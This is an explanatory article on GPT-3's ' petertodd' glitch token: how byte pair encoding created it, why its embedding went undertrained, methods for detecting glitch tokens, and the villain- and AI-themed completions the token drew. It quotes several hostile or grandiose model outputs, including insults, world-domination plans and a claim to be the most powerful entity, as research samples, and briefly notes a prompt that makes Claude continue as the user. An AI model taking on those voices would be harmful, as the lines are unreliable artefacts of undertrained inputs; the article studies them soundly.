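# The ' petertodd' glitch token and GPT-3's menacing completions

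## How a username became a token that GPT-3 barely knew

The string ' petertodd', with a space in front, is one of the 50,257 text fragments, or tokens, that make up all the input and output of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It is one of about 140 "glitch tokens", which cause erratic behaviour when they appear in a prompt, and it stood out because GPT-3 so often produced menacing text around it. The string is also the online handle of Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, but nothing in GPT-3's output is evidence about him.

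Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across glitch tokens in January 2023 at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers. They were clustering the tokens of GPT-J, an open model that shares GPT-3's vocabulary, by the numbers the model uses to represent them. A handful of odd strings, including ' SolidGoldMagikarp', kept turning up near the centre of all the tokens. ChatGPT and GPT-3 then failed to repeat these strings when asked. ChatGPT answered "distribute" for ' SolidGoldMagikarp' and "182" for ' TheNitromeFan'.

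To find the rest of the glitch tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta, an early GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. They ran it at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token. The model repeated most tokens correctly, which left a few thousand suspects. They then tested these on ChatGPT in lists of fifty and narrowed them to 374. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), they class 133 of these as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused", and they concede that the boundary is fuzzy.

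### How byte pair encoding produced ' petertodd'

Before text reaches a language model, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, so the model works on numbers rather than letters. OpenAI made the list for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, before training that model, and reused it for GPT-3.

The list was built with byte pair encoding. This method starts with the 256 possible bytes, which are enough to spell anything a computer can store. It finds the two pieces that most often appear side by side in a large sample of text, joins them into a new piece, adds that piece to the list and counts again. In English text, early rounds join a space with 't' and 'h' with 'e', and soon afterwards another round joins those two pieces into ' the'. OpenAI stopped after 50,000 rounds. The bytes, the joined pieces and one marker for the end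 of a document add up to 50,257.

Tokens are numbered in the order of the rounds that created them, so a token's number roughly indicates how common it was in the sample. The number of ' petertodd' is 37444, which means that after about 37,200 rounds, the most frequent remaining pair was ' pet' followed by 'ertodd'. An earlier round had added 'ertodd' in the same way. Byte pair encoding never deletes a piece after merging it into a longer one, so GPT-3's vocabulary also contains 'ertodd', although those six letters hardly ever occur together outside this name.

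The tokenizer splits new text by applying the joins in the order it learned them. The username 'hamishpetertodd' becomes 'ham', 'ish', 'pet', 'ertodd'. The invented word ' tertodd' becomes ' t' and 'ertodd', but ' repeatertodd' becomes ' repe', 'ater', 't', 'odd', because the join that makes 'ater' comes earlier in the order and uses the 'er' that 'ertodd' would need.

The tokenizer treats a space as part of the word that follows it, so the handle in the middle of a sentence becomes the single token 37444. Directly after a slash, as in a web address, the same nine letters become 'pet' and 'ertodd'. An experimenter who leaves out the space is therefore testing different tokens. A newspaper's "Peter Todd" becomes two ordinary tokens, one for a common first name and one for a common surname, so most writing about people with that name doesn't contain token 37444.

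### Where the names came from

Most glitch tokens come from text that a machine or a person repeated an enormous number of times. Several are usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. ' SolidGoldMagikarp', ' TheNitromeFan', ' RandomRedditorWithNo', ' Smartstocks' and ' Adinida' all match names on the forum's leaderboard, and nobody seriously disputes that they come from those users. ' davidjl' probably belongs with them. In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, the software developer Simon Willison points to the user davidjl123, who had 163,477 posts there, but he writes only that the token "might" refer to that user. The tokenizer separates letters from numerals, so the token could come from that username even though it lacks the digits. It is less clear which text in OpenAI's sample the names came from.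 It could have been the comment threads, the leaderboard, or a copy of the leaderboard in a GitHub repository.

A second large family of glitch tokens traces back to Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. ' Mechdragon', ' Skydragon' and 'TAMADRA' are monsters in the game, ' Leilan' is one of its characters, and 'aterasu' and 'uyomi' are the ends of Amaterasu and Tsukuyomi, two Japanese deities who also appear in it. The Japanese for "thirty-one" also seems to have entered GPT-3's vocabulary through the game, which had a tie-in dungeon for the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins. These tokens probably came from dumps of the game's text, though nobody has found the files. Other glitch tokens are variable names from the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program, lines from Minecraft logs, and field names from the back end of a web shop. Still others are runs of the garbage characters 'ÃÂ' in lengths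 of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which byte pair encoding produces by repeatedly joining a piece to itself in a very long corrupted passage.

The tokens ' petertodd' and ' gmaxwell' are almost certainly the handles of the Bitcoin developers Peter Todd and Greg Maxwell. When a reader asked text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, for words associated with ' gmaxwell', its list began with cryptocurrency, blockchain and Bitcoin. How the handles became frequent enough to get their own tokens is less clear. Maxwell guessed that hostile Reddit comments about both men went into the tokenizer's sample, and that OpenAI filtered such material out of the training data after noticing that a model in development produced defamatory text about them. Others challenged this, and no evidence for it has emerged.

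The token may have a more ordinary origin. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) examined the published tokenizer data of StarCoder2, a code model, and traced several strange long tokens to a single document that repeated a string of dummy Latin. Swiss German words had entered the same vocabulary through one file of Wordle solutions, sorted by dialect. One long chat log or code archive with ' petertodd' on every other line could likewise have been enough to create the token. This is also a guess, but it requires fewer assumptions.

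### A place in the vocabulary and hardly any training

The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in GPT-J. These numbers are random before training begins. Each time the token occurs in the training text, training adjusts its numbers slightly to improve the model's predictions, and over many occurrences the embeddings of related tokens become more similar.

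If a token was common in the tokenizer's sample but almost absent from the training text, its embedding gets little direct training. The embedding stays near its initial values or shifts through side effects of training. When somebody types the string into a prompt, the rest of the network receives an input it has hardly been trained to handle. This explains erratic output in general, but not why the output around ' petertodd' was hostile.

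Some of the early evidence came from the positions of token embeddings. In GPT-J, the average token is 1.003 from the centre of all the embeddings, while ' SolidGoldMagikarp' is only 0.063 away. Glitch tokens are also close to the centre in the smallest GPT-2 model. But in GPT2-xl, the largest, Rumbelow and Watkins found them far from it. The average distance there is 1.84, and ' TheNitrome' is among the farthest tokens at 3.32. Closeness to the centre therefore cannot by itself explain the glitches. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the glitch tokens' embeddings stayed close to their starting values, which differed between models. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's embeddings, so nobody outside the company could measure these distances in the model that wrote the ' petertodd' texts.

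In a more telling test of repetition, they showed each model three examples of a string followed by the same string, then gave it a fourth string to copy. GPT-J copied all 100 English words and all 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits, but only 17 of 85 glitch tokens. The smallest GPT-2 copied 18 of the 85, and GPT2-xl copied 43. The glitch tokens' odd appearance evidently doesn't explain the failures, since GPT-J copied even odder nonsense without error. The model receives a nonsense string as several short, familiar tokens, but it receives ' SolidGoldMagikarp' as a single unfamiliar token.

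GPT-3 also repeats the 241 "merely confused" tokens badly, but its errors make sense. Most of these tokens are fragments of longer words, as 'ertain' is of 'certain'. ChatGPT returned "website" for 'bsite', "sovereignty" for 'ignty' and "physics" for 'ysics'. Such fragments seldom occur alone, but when they do, in a typing error or across a line break, for example, the writer nearly always meant the whole word, and the model has learned this. With a glitch token, the answer has no visible relation to the string. The sorting was rough, and Rumbelow and Watkins later moved ' Leilan' and 'aterasu' off the "merely confused" list.

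The reason the training text held so little of this material is disputed. Rumbelow and Watkins first supposed that OpenAI built the vocabulary from a raw scrape of the web, then trained its models on more carefully chosen text that left out log files, shop back ends and counting threads. This is plausible for r/counting, because a quality filter would throw away a comment that consists of one number. Maxwell's account is a more specific version of the same idea.

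The opposing view is that nobody removed the strings and they were merely rare. OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training data, contains some of them. The glitch token ' practition' appears there 13 times, mostly in misspellings, because ' practitioner' and ' practitioners' have their own tokens, which cover every normal use. Rarity could explain a case like that without a filter. The link between ' gmaxwell' and Bitcoin also suggests that the token appeared at least occasionally in training, since a token that never did should have no associations.

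Both accounts may hold for different tokens, and a filter can let a few examples through. The question remains open for ' petertodd' in GPT-3 because OpenAI has published neither the tokenizer's sample nor the full training set. I think the evidence supports only the claim that the token was rare in the training data. Complete absence looks unlikely, given how often its completions mention cryptocurrency.

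### Testing the explanation on other models

Land and Bartolo, of the AI company Cohere, turned the under-training explanation into a search method that needs no access to training data. They first set aside tokens that ordinary text can never produce, then rank the rest by how untrained their embeddings look, in a way that depends on the model's design.

Some models keep separate tables for input and output embeddings. Many training procedures also shrink a model's weights slightly at every step, which is called weight decay. A token that never occurs in training gets no updates to offset this shrinkage, so its input embedding tends towards zero, and a small length ‖e‖ suggests that the token was undertrained. GPT-2 uses one table for both input and output, so every training step pushes the embeddings of tokens that are never the correct next token in a shared direction. Land and Bartolo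 average the embeddings of some tokens that are sure to be unused, call the result u, and compute the cosine distance 1 − (e·u)/(‖e‖‖u‖) for each token. A value near zero means that the token's embedding points in nearly the same direction as the average of the unused ones.

The last step is a behavioural test in which they prompt the model to repeat each token in the top 2% of the ranking. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt.

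Land and Bartolo could check their ranking against actual token counts for one model, OLMo v1.7, an open model whose developers supplied counts from its training data. The indicators tracked how often each token had occurred, over ten orders of magnitude. When Land and Bartolo ran the repetition step on all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed, and over nine-tenths of those were already in the top 2% of the ranking. The OLMo comparison is the most direct support for the explanation because it links the state of a token's embedding to how often the token appeared in training.

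Their comparison of models that share a tokenizer supports it from another side:

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed, of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's own | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | taken over from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | taken over from GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | built on the model's own training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | taken over from GPT-NeoX, with small changes | 178 of 993 |

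GPT-NeoX and OLMo have nearly the same vocabulary, but OLMo has almost eighteen times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. The vocabulary matched GPT-NeoX's training text better than OLMo's. ' SolidGoldMagikarp' is on the confirmed list for GPT-J and Phi-2 but not for GPT-2, so even the most famous glitch token is under-trained only in some models. GPT-3 also took its tokenizer from GPT-2, and its situation is closer to GPT-J's than to GPT-NeoX's.

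One of the old usernames survived in GPT-4. Willison collected examples of the model turning ' davidjl' into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL", and reported that the string had its own token. He presumed that the token dated from GPT-2, but GPT-4 has a newer and larger tokenizer, so the same sort of Reddit text may also have been in the sample used to build it. Land and Bartolo found by prompting that every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many strings of this kind, and that GPT-4o, which has a different vocabulary, had new ones, some apparently from Chinese advertisements.

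Later detectors rely less on what an embedding looks like. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2026) searches for tokens that leave the model unsure what comes next. It prompts the model to repeat a token and computes the entropy of the prediction, H = −Σ p log p, summed over every possible next token. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many candidates. Because computing this for a whole vocabulary is slow, the method starts from one token, uses the gradient to estimate the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours, computes the exact value for the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from the highest of those. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it under three different prompts. On ten models from 2023 and 2024, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it proposed were real glitch tokens, about 10% more than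 earlier detectors achieved.

The best evidence on current models is *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026), which tested the entire vocabulary of ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, and reports that between 11.86% and 19.50% of tokens are glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo gave 0.1–1% as typical, but most of the difference comes from the definition. Tang and colleagues ask the model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and they class the token as a glitch if the model fails any one of these tasks. Many models are poor at counting letters for reasons that have little to do with rare tokens. On repetition alone, *GlitchPatch* still reports 11,733 failures in Llama 3.1 8B, against the 556 that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Land and Bartolo's test was much stricter, because they checked only the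 most suspicious 2% of tokens and required a near-zero probability in every prompt, while Tang and colleagues count any answer that is not an exact match as a failure.

Their repair method also tests the cause. It leaves the model unchanged and replaces the glitch token with other tokens that spell the same characters. For ' petertodd', these might be ' pet', 'er', 't' and 'odd'. The program tries up to eight such spellings for each token in advance and stores the one that works best. This repaired 85.10% of the glitch tokens on average, and 82.24% of those the model had failed to repeat. Since the characters stayed the same, the problem in these cases was the token rather than the text.

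Deleting glitch tokens from the tokenizer works less well, because byte pair encoding builds long tokens out of short ones. In Qwen3.8, the fragment 'rastructure' is a glitch token, but the tokenizer uses it to build 'Infrastructure', which the model handles well. Removing the merges behind all the glitch tokens fixed 40.73% of them but broke 6.48% of the normal tokens. Because normal tokens are far more numerous, total failures increased.

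Tang and colleagues also name GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 as models with glitch tokens, but they measured only open models and cite forum posts for these three. The post on Opus 5, Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), describes a prompt made of ordinary words, not a glitch token. The prompt breaks off after "see the below" and a dash, and Claude completes it as though it were writing the user's message.

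## What happened when GPT-3 was asked to repeat the token

To study the oddest tokens more closely, Rumbelow and Watkins wrote twelve versions of a request such as "Please repeat the string ' petertodd' back to me" and ran them on davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0. The versions differed only slightly in wording and quotation marks, but this often changed the reply completely. Rumbelow and Watkins put 133 tokens through all twelve, often several times each, and collected many thousands of completions.

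Many of the replies were strange, even with this polite wording. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, report that 'StreamerBot' drew "You're a jerk" and '?????-?????-' drew a cruder insult. Other tokens produced evasions such as "I can't hear you" or a notice that the user lacked authorisation. About 15% of all completions contained 'newcom', a fragment of "newcomer" that isn't itself a glitch token. Sometimes the model spelled out a different word letter by letter without being asked to. It spelled 'SpaceEngineers' as "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D", and ' petertodd' as NUTS AND BALLS or NUTMAN, with a hyphen after each letter.

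In *' petertodd''s last stand* (2024), Watkins recounts that one afternoon in mid-January 2023 he made the request slightly ruder by changing its ending to "back to me immediately!" He only later noticed that he had left in the "Please". The next token on his list was ' petertodd'. In about half of the runs, the model replied "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!", with hyphens between the letters. In the other half, it wrote a capital N followed by "n-n-n" without end.

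Watkins searched for the sentence online and found no source, so the model probably did not copy it from a well-known text. In *The ' petertodd' phenomenon* (2023), he writes that the same wording produced nothing noteworthy with any other glitch token. But he gives no counts, and swapping single for double quotation marks could change a reply just as much, so the experiment doesn't show that the model was reacting to rudeness. The sentence is also one of the most striking results among thousands, and Watkins found it with a wording he tried on a whim.

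### A sentence built from near-ties

When Watkins repeated the experiment in late 2023, the stuttering reply still appeared, but the "madness" sentence did not. In its place was a reply that began "NOTHING IS FAIRE NOW THAT IS" and then looped. The old and new versions were identical through the first thirteen letters, ending at "F-A-I-R-".

He then tried to recover the original reply. He gave the model the prompt and the opening of the old reply, and looked at the five tokens it ranked most likely to come next. If the top token led away from the old sentence, he chose a lower-ranked one that fitted and continued from there. In this hyphenated style, each capital letter and each hyphen is a separate token, so the model produces the sentence one character at a time.

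After "F-A-I-R-", the letter 'E' scored −1.6255 and 'I' scored −1.6530. These scores are almost certainly log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of probabilities the model has already computed over its whole vocabulary. On this reading, a score s corresponds to a probability of eˢ, so 'E' had a probability of 19.7% and 'I' had 19.1%. Watkins calls the scores logits, the raw numbers from which a model computes probabilities, and converts each set of five into probabilities that add up to 1, which gives 'E' 27%. A reader who had inspected OpenAI's output describes the scores as log-probabilities, and the arithmetic is consistent with this, since the five probabilities here add up to 0.72 and leave 0.28 for the other 50,252 tokens. Watkins had also noticed, on other prompts, that the actual probabilities seemed to be about half of his estimates.

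The table converts his published scores in the same way, for the five places where he had to pass over the model's first choice:

| Reply so far ends in | Model's first choice | Needed for the old sentence |
|---|---|---|
| F-A-I-R- | E, 19.7% | I, 19.1% (second) |
| W-O-R-L-D | line break, 39.8% | hyphen, 36.6% (second) |
| O-F-M-A- | K, 20.8% | D, 18.2% (third) |
| M-A-D-N-E-S-S | line break, 39.0% | hyphen, 37.0% (second) |
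| M-A-D-N-E-S-S- | line break, 32.6% | exclamation mark, 20.5% (second) |

At the third fork, 'N' had a probability of 20.3%, between those of 'K' and 'D'. In some runs the model chose 'N' and wrote "world of manipulation". Choosing 'K' led to "OF MAKE BITTER THAN THING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD" and then a loop. After 'D', a hyphen had a probability of 96%, and the model completed "madness" without further help.

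"Madness" was one of several endings with similar probabilities, so a very small change in the numbers could replace it with another. The bleak tone was less likely to change, because "Nothing is fair" came before any of the points where the endings diverged, and "manipulation" is about as bleak as "madness".

There are two reasons for caution about the exact percentages. The scores come from the late-2023 model, whereas in January the model had produced the whole sentence by taking the most likely token at each step, so the top options may not have been so close to a tie at these points then. Also, the prompts Watkins printed for the reconstruction lack the quotation mark that opened the model's reply, which may be why the 'E' route led to the loop in the full run but to a line break and "Nothing is fair" after the restart.

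### Why temperature 0 still gave different replies

At temperature 0, the same prompt should always produce the same text, but GPT-3's completions varied. In a footnote to his 2024 post, Watkins attributes this to the temperature setting. The sampling formula divides each score by the temperature, and because a computer can't divide by zero, the software has to use a tiny positive number instead. Two tokens with close scores might then both have a chance of being chosen.

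This can't explain why the replies split roughly evenly. Even at a temperature of 0.001, the gap of 0.0275 between 'E' and 'I' would favour 'E' by nearly a trillion to one. The reader who had inspected OpenAI's output offered a better explanation in a comment on *' petertodd''s last stand*. The model always chose the token with the highest score, but the scores differed slightly from call to call. Watkins had also seen 'E' and 'I' change places between runs.

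Rounding is the most likely cause, as Rumbelow and Watkins had guessed in their first post on glitch tokens. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the sum of thousands of them depends very slightly on the order of addition, and graphics chips don't always add in the same order. Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that this was happening in GPT-3. Rounding would also affect ordinary prompts, but usually with no visible difference, because the most likely token was much more probable than the next.

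Rumbelow and Watkins also suggested that glitch tokens made the effect more visible. If the model has learned little about a token, it may spread its probability over many continuations, which makes near-ties more common. Watkins had the impression that replies varied more with glitch tokens, but he never measured this.

A tiny difference, such as 'I' instead of 'E', can have large consequences because each token the model outputs becomes part of the input for every later one. The stuttering reply must have split off in the same way just after the first "N-", where one run continued with 'O' and another with a lowercase 'n'.

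### How a model that reads tokens can spell

GPT-3 receives the word ' cheese' as the single number 9891. To spell it in capitals with hyphens, it has to produce eleven other numbers, and nothing in 9891 indicates the word's letters. Even so, *The "spelling miracle"* (Watkins, 2023) reports that davinci-instruct-beta, given only one worked example, could spell about 85% of the tokens tested, which were roughly 60% of the vocabulary. The title comes from Google researchers who had been surprised by the same ability.

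Part of the explanation may be that the same word can be encoded as many different tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) lists variants of "strawberry" with and without a capital, a leading space or a punctuation mark, and counts 22 distinct tokens among them. A model that learns how words are spelled can connect these variants without memorising each one. This explains why knowing spelling would help a model predict text, but not how the model learns it during training.

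At least some knowledge of spelling is in the embeddings. Itzhak and Levy (2022), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, found that the embeddings of GPT-2 and RoBERTa each held enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary. Watkins and Joseph Bloom (2023), in *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, looked only at the first letter. For each letter of the alphabet, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds one direction in the space of embeddings. They then predicted a token's first letter by choosing the letter whose direction made the smallest angle with the token's embedding. This was correct for more than 97% of the 44,634 tokens made up of three or more English letters.

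A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Watkins and Bloom also altered the embeddings. GPT-J gave ' broccoli' a different first letter when they moved its embedding away from the direction for B, and spelled it with a K when they moved the embedding towards the direction for K. There were some exceptions, but the experiment is good evidence that GPT-J uses these directions when it spells.

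The probes explain much less about ' petertodd'. They concern GPT-J rather than GPT-3, and they identify only a token's first letter. An accuracy of 97% also allows about 1,300 errors, several times the number of glitch tokens, so it does not show whether the method works for tokens the model had barely been trained on. GPT-3 got the first letter of ' petertodd' wrong. NUTS AND BALLS, NUTMAN and NOTHING all begin with N, and N was also by far its most probable first letter when Watkins asked directly for a spelling. The token's embedding in GPT-3 may have pointed towards N, but nobody outside OpenAI could check.

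Watkins suggests that the reply started as a failed spelling and turned into a message. The most likely opening was "N-A-T-" with one version of his spelling request, but "N-O-T-" was just as likely with another. After "N-O-T-", the text looked more like a message in hyphenated capitals than a misspelled name, and each further letter strengthened that resemblance. In a comment on *The "spelling miracle"*, the reader AdamYedidia compares this to a model that happens to begin the Gettysburg Address, where the first few letters are very unlikely but nearly every letter after them is easy to predict.

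Watkins could produce the same switch with a well-known name. Asked to spell ' Nixon', the model gave plausible attempts such as NICKSON. When he then added "I-R-E-P-R-E-S-E-N-T-", the model continued with a rambling hyphenated statement that touched on the Seventies, the Cold War and power. This isn't a well-controlled test, because he supplied the first words and picked among the likely branches. But it suggests that GPT-3 could write sentences in this format without a glitch token, and that the name in the prompt influenced their subject.

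### What changed in 2023, and what nobody can rerun

Around 14 February 2023, ChatGPT began to repeat ' SolidGoldMagikarp' without difficulty, and its poems about ' petertodd' became bland praise of the Bitcoin developer. Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that ChatGPT appeared to have been "patched", and many readers assumed OpenAI was responding to their discovery. Watkins now thinks it more likely that OpenAI had, for unrelated reasons, moved ChatGPT to a version with a newer tokenizer of about 100,000 tokens. That tokenizer probably splits the string into ' pet', 'erto' and 'dd', which the model had seen often enough to handle. The later repair method of Tang and colleagues works on the same principle, replacing a glitch token with other tokens that contain the same letters.

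The behavior of davinci-instruct-beta also changed, although GPT-3 kept the old vocabulary. Early in 2023 it answered '?????-?????-' with an insult every time, as the AI safety educator Rob Miles showed in a YouTube video. By late December it repeated the token correctly in 97 of 100 runs and gave the insult in the other three. Rumbelow and Watkins had at first called such tokens "unspeakable", which was evidently too strong.

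From these changes, Watkins inferred that OpenAI had tuned the model further during the year, which is possible, but the outputs don't establish it. At temperature 0, the share of runs that give a particular reply depends on which of two close candidates comes out ahead after rounding, so it doesn't measure the probability the model assigns to that reply. A small shift in the scores could therefore turn 100% into 3%, and new hardware or a different numerical precision might cause such a shift without any further training.

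OpenAI withdrew all the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024. Until then, anyone with access to its public Playground could have run the prompt. Now nobody outside the company can count how often the "madness" sentence appeared, test the "immediately!" wording on other tokens with proper controls, or obtain the scores of the January 2023 version. Watkins's published completions and the screen recordings he made late in 2023 remain, but the recordings show the model after it had changed.

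Open models allow only indirect tests. GPT-2 and GPT-J also mishandle glitch tokens, but their replies are mostly duller. When asked to repeat one, the largest GPT-2 sometimes claimed to be the most powerful entity in the universe. Another reader of Watkins's 2024 post pointed out that researchers can make new glitch tokens by adding an untrained token to an open model. However, testing such a token would not show what GPT-3 had learned about ' petertodd'.

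## The villains, the AI and the goddess in GPT-3's completions

Watkins also asked GPT-3 models questions about ' petertodd' and had them write poems and stories about it. For most prompts he collected about 250 completions at temperature 0.7, at which the models often pick a token other than the most likely one. In *The ' petertodd' phenomenon* he published the full sets alongside the lines that had struck him most. The full sets are much better evidence than the selected lines, because anyone who reads thousands of completions will find some frightening ones.

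Completions from the base model davinci and from davinci-instruct-beta tended to be about villains, tyrants and destruction. Those from the more polite text-davinci-003 tended to be about artificial intelligence or to change the subject, most often to a goddess called Leilan.

### Villains in davinci and davinci-instruct-beta

The answers from davinci-instruct-beta depended heavily on how Watkins phrased the question. When he asked "What can you tell me about the string ' petertodd'?", the model often wrote about a different word, such as "nanometre", "neutron", "minutemen" or "midnight". Many of these words began with N, like the model's attempts to spell the token, but they shared no theme. When he asked "So what's the deal with ' petertodd'?", the most common substitutes were "tyrant", "antagonist", "entitlement" and "neoliberalism".

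Watkins lists 22 substitutes for the second question. Several are hostile, such as "despot" and "fascist", but "antidote", "antitrust" and "neologism" are not. Fifteen of the 22 begin with "ant" or N, so the words resemble one another in spelling as well as in meaning.

He then asked the same model for poems and archived 400 of them without selection. The ones he quotes are about rot, insects, tyranny and the end of the world, though one just says "I don't know what / this is, / but I'm sure / it's bad." He reports that hopeful poems were much rarer, and that many others rambled or dealt with cryptocurrency. He didn't count how many were dark.

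Base davinci rarely wrote a poem when asked, but it readily told stories. Watkins prompted it with "Tell me the story of petertodd and the duck", then tried other animals. The stories included a dead swan that turns the water black and a God stuck in a loop, punishing a horse. When he used ' Leilan' in the same prompt, the story was more likely to be about a little girl who nurses a wounded duck back to health. So the folktale format alone doesn't explain the cruelty, though Watkins gives no counts for either token.

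He gives a rough count for a plainer opening, "This is the tale of petertodd and". Almost 20% of 250 completions from davinci-instruct-beta involved a quest to rule or destroy the world or the universe. That seems high for such a neutral prompt, but he gives no figure for any other name to compare it with. At temperature 0, base davinci continued the same prompt with a story in which ' petertodd' saves the world.

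The most systematic evidence of antagonism comes from a set of prompts about fictional and religious characters. Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta which character from the Bible was most closely related to ' petertodd', told it to give one name only, and ran this 250 times. He then swapped the Bible for other settings:

| Setting | Most frequent answer | Runners-up |
|---|---|---|
| The Bible | Satan, 75 | Judas Iscariot, 22; the Devil, 15 |
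| The Lord of the Rings | Sauron, 78 | Gollum, 71; the Balrog, 20 |
| Harry Potter | Voldemort, 89 | Albus Dumbledore, 25; Severus Snape, 22 |
| Star Wars | Darth Sidious, 93 | Jar Jar Binks, 40; Darth Vader, 39 |
| Star Trek | Q, 131 | the Borg, 11; Data, 9 |
| Doctor Who | The Master, 151 | The Doctor, 55; the Daleks, 17 |
| Shakespeare | Iago, 78 | Macbeth, 20; King Lear and Hamlet, 13 each |
| The Simpsons | Mr Burns, 47 | Ned Flanders and Nelson Muntz, 28 each |
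| Comic books | Ultron, 53 | Galactus, 18; Doctor Doom, 14 |
| Greek mythology | Prometheus, 60 | Hades, 13; Eris, 12 |
| Hindu deities | Shiva, 58 | Vishnu, 48; Brahma, 41 |
| Tarot cards | The Tower, 142 | The Devil, 35; The Fool, 19 |

In most settings, the top answer is the chief villain or close to it. The Tower, which won the Tarot round easily, traditionally stands for sudden, violent change. The Master may have scored high partly because Doctor Who, as Watkins points out, has an unusually clear pairing of one hero and one villain.

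The pattern is weaker elsewhere. Shiva is a destroyer, but he came only slightly ahead of Vishnu and Brahma, the other two gods of the Hindu trinity, and all three are well known. Prometheus stole fire for humanity and is more a rebel than a villain. Jar Jar Binks, a clumsy comic figure, appeared in one more completion than Darth Vader. The comic-book counts add up to 273 rather than 250, so at least one of them is wrong.

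A larger weakness is that Watkins reports no control results for any of these tallies, although he says that his data files include controls with randomly chosen tokens "where appropriate". It is therefore unclear how often davinci-instruct-beta would have answered "Satan" for another glitch token or an invented name. Fame alone is a poor explanation, though, since the names he lists don't include such famous heroes as Jesus, Moses, Frodo, Harry Potter and Luke Skywalker. The tallies are good evidence that davinci-instruct-beta tended to name villains when a prompt contained ' petertodd', but they don't show that this tendency was peculiar to the token.

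### Prompts that suggested their own answer

Many of the most dramatic passages in Watkins's post come from prompts that already contained a strange or grand idea. For the "planet" prompt, he gave base davinci the words "If ' petertodd' were an astronomical object, it would be a" and expected "black hole". The model wrote "planet", compared controlling ' petertodd' to lifting a hippo with tweezers, and then called it a self-modifying loop. Watkins added these lines to the prompt and ran it again, and the model produced long, malevolent speeches, which he likens to the work of someone who wants to drive the reader mad.

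By then, the prompt contained GPT-3's own description of an uncontrollable thing that rewrites itself. A model trained to continue text might well continue similarly with an ordinary name in place of ' petertodd', and Watkins doesn't report trying one.

The "deity" prompts have a similar problem. They open with "In conversation with the deity ' petertodd'", then Watkins calls it an honour to meet the deity and asks about its policy towards Earth and humanity. Base davinci answered as a god, cold in one run and bureaucratic in another, where it was devoted to maximising "absorptive capacity". A later prompt told the model that ' petertodd' had "surfaced" inside an advanced language model and combined a cryptocurrency developer, a dark wizard and a terrifying monster. The model responded with plans for world domination, which Watkins concedes were not very surprising.

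Other striking lines have familiar sources. In one, ' petertodd' feels no pity, remorse or fear and will never stop until you are dead, which is nearly word for word a speech about the killer robot in *The Terminator*. Another, "' petertodd' doesn't sleep, it waits", is a Chuck Norris joke with the name changed. The model didn't invent the menace in these lines, but they still show that it put the token where a menacing figure belonged.

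Watkins also concludes that davinci and davinci-instruct-beta strongly associated ' petertodd' with entropy, the physical measure of disorder. He lists examples rather than giving a count, and the case is much weaker than the one for villains. One example comes from the planet prompt, another from a simulated Leilan he had asked about ' petertodd', and a third from ChatGPT, which was writing about the "absorptive capacity" idea.

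### Powerful AI in text-davinci-003

The character prompts gave milder results in text-davinci-003. Its most frequent biblical answer was Melchizedek, a priest and king, and its Shakespearean answer was Prospero. Its Harry Potter answer was Snape, and its Tarot answer was the Hermit. This shows that the wording of the prompts didn't lead every model to name a villain.

Watkins found a similar change when he prompted each model, at temperature 0, for the archetype ' petertodd' represented. Base davinci and davinci-instruct-beta produced the anti-hero, and text-davinci-003 produced the hero. Watkins calls this a reversal, but he bases this on very few completions, and an anti-hero is a flawed protagonist rather than a villain.

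For Star Wars and Star Trek, text-davinci-003 most often chose C-3PO and Data, a robot and an android. Watkins tested the link with AI more carefully than anything else about the token, using two control strings. One was 'petertogg', an invented name that GPT-3's tokenizer would split into several ordinary tokens. The other was ' gmaxwell', a glitch token that is also a Bitcoin developer's handle.

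| Prompt to text-davinci-003 | petertodd | petertogg | gmaxwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me something reassuring about …" | about 15% | none | none |
| "What do you get when you cross … with language?" | about 35% | about 4% | 6% |
| "What do you get if you allowed … to steer human civilisation?" | almost 60% | about 4% | about 4% |

Each figure is the share of completions that mention AI, except the 15%, which counts only completions that describe ' petertodd' as a powerful AI system, usually called Proteus. The 60% also includes mentions of computer algorithms. If Watkins ran each prompt the usual 250 times, chance could hardly explain gaps this large. The controls also show that the questions alone seldom led the model to mention AI, even when they referred to steering civilisation.

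Still, ' gmaxwell' is only one glitch token, and text-davinci-003 already associated it with Bitcoin. Tokens without such a clear association would have made a harder test, and some of them also seem to have led to AI. When Watkins asked text-davinci-003 what kind of technology it would associate with ' Leilan', 62% of 250 completions mentioned AI and 28% mentioned robotics. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because the question asks for a technology. But davinci-instruct-beta mentioned AI or robotics in only 3.2% of its answers to the same question, so part of the AI theme may come from text-davinci-003 rather than from ' petertodd'.

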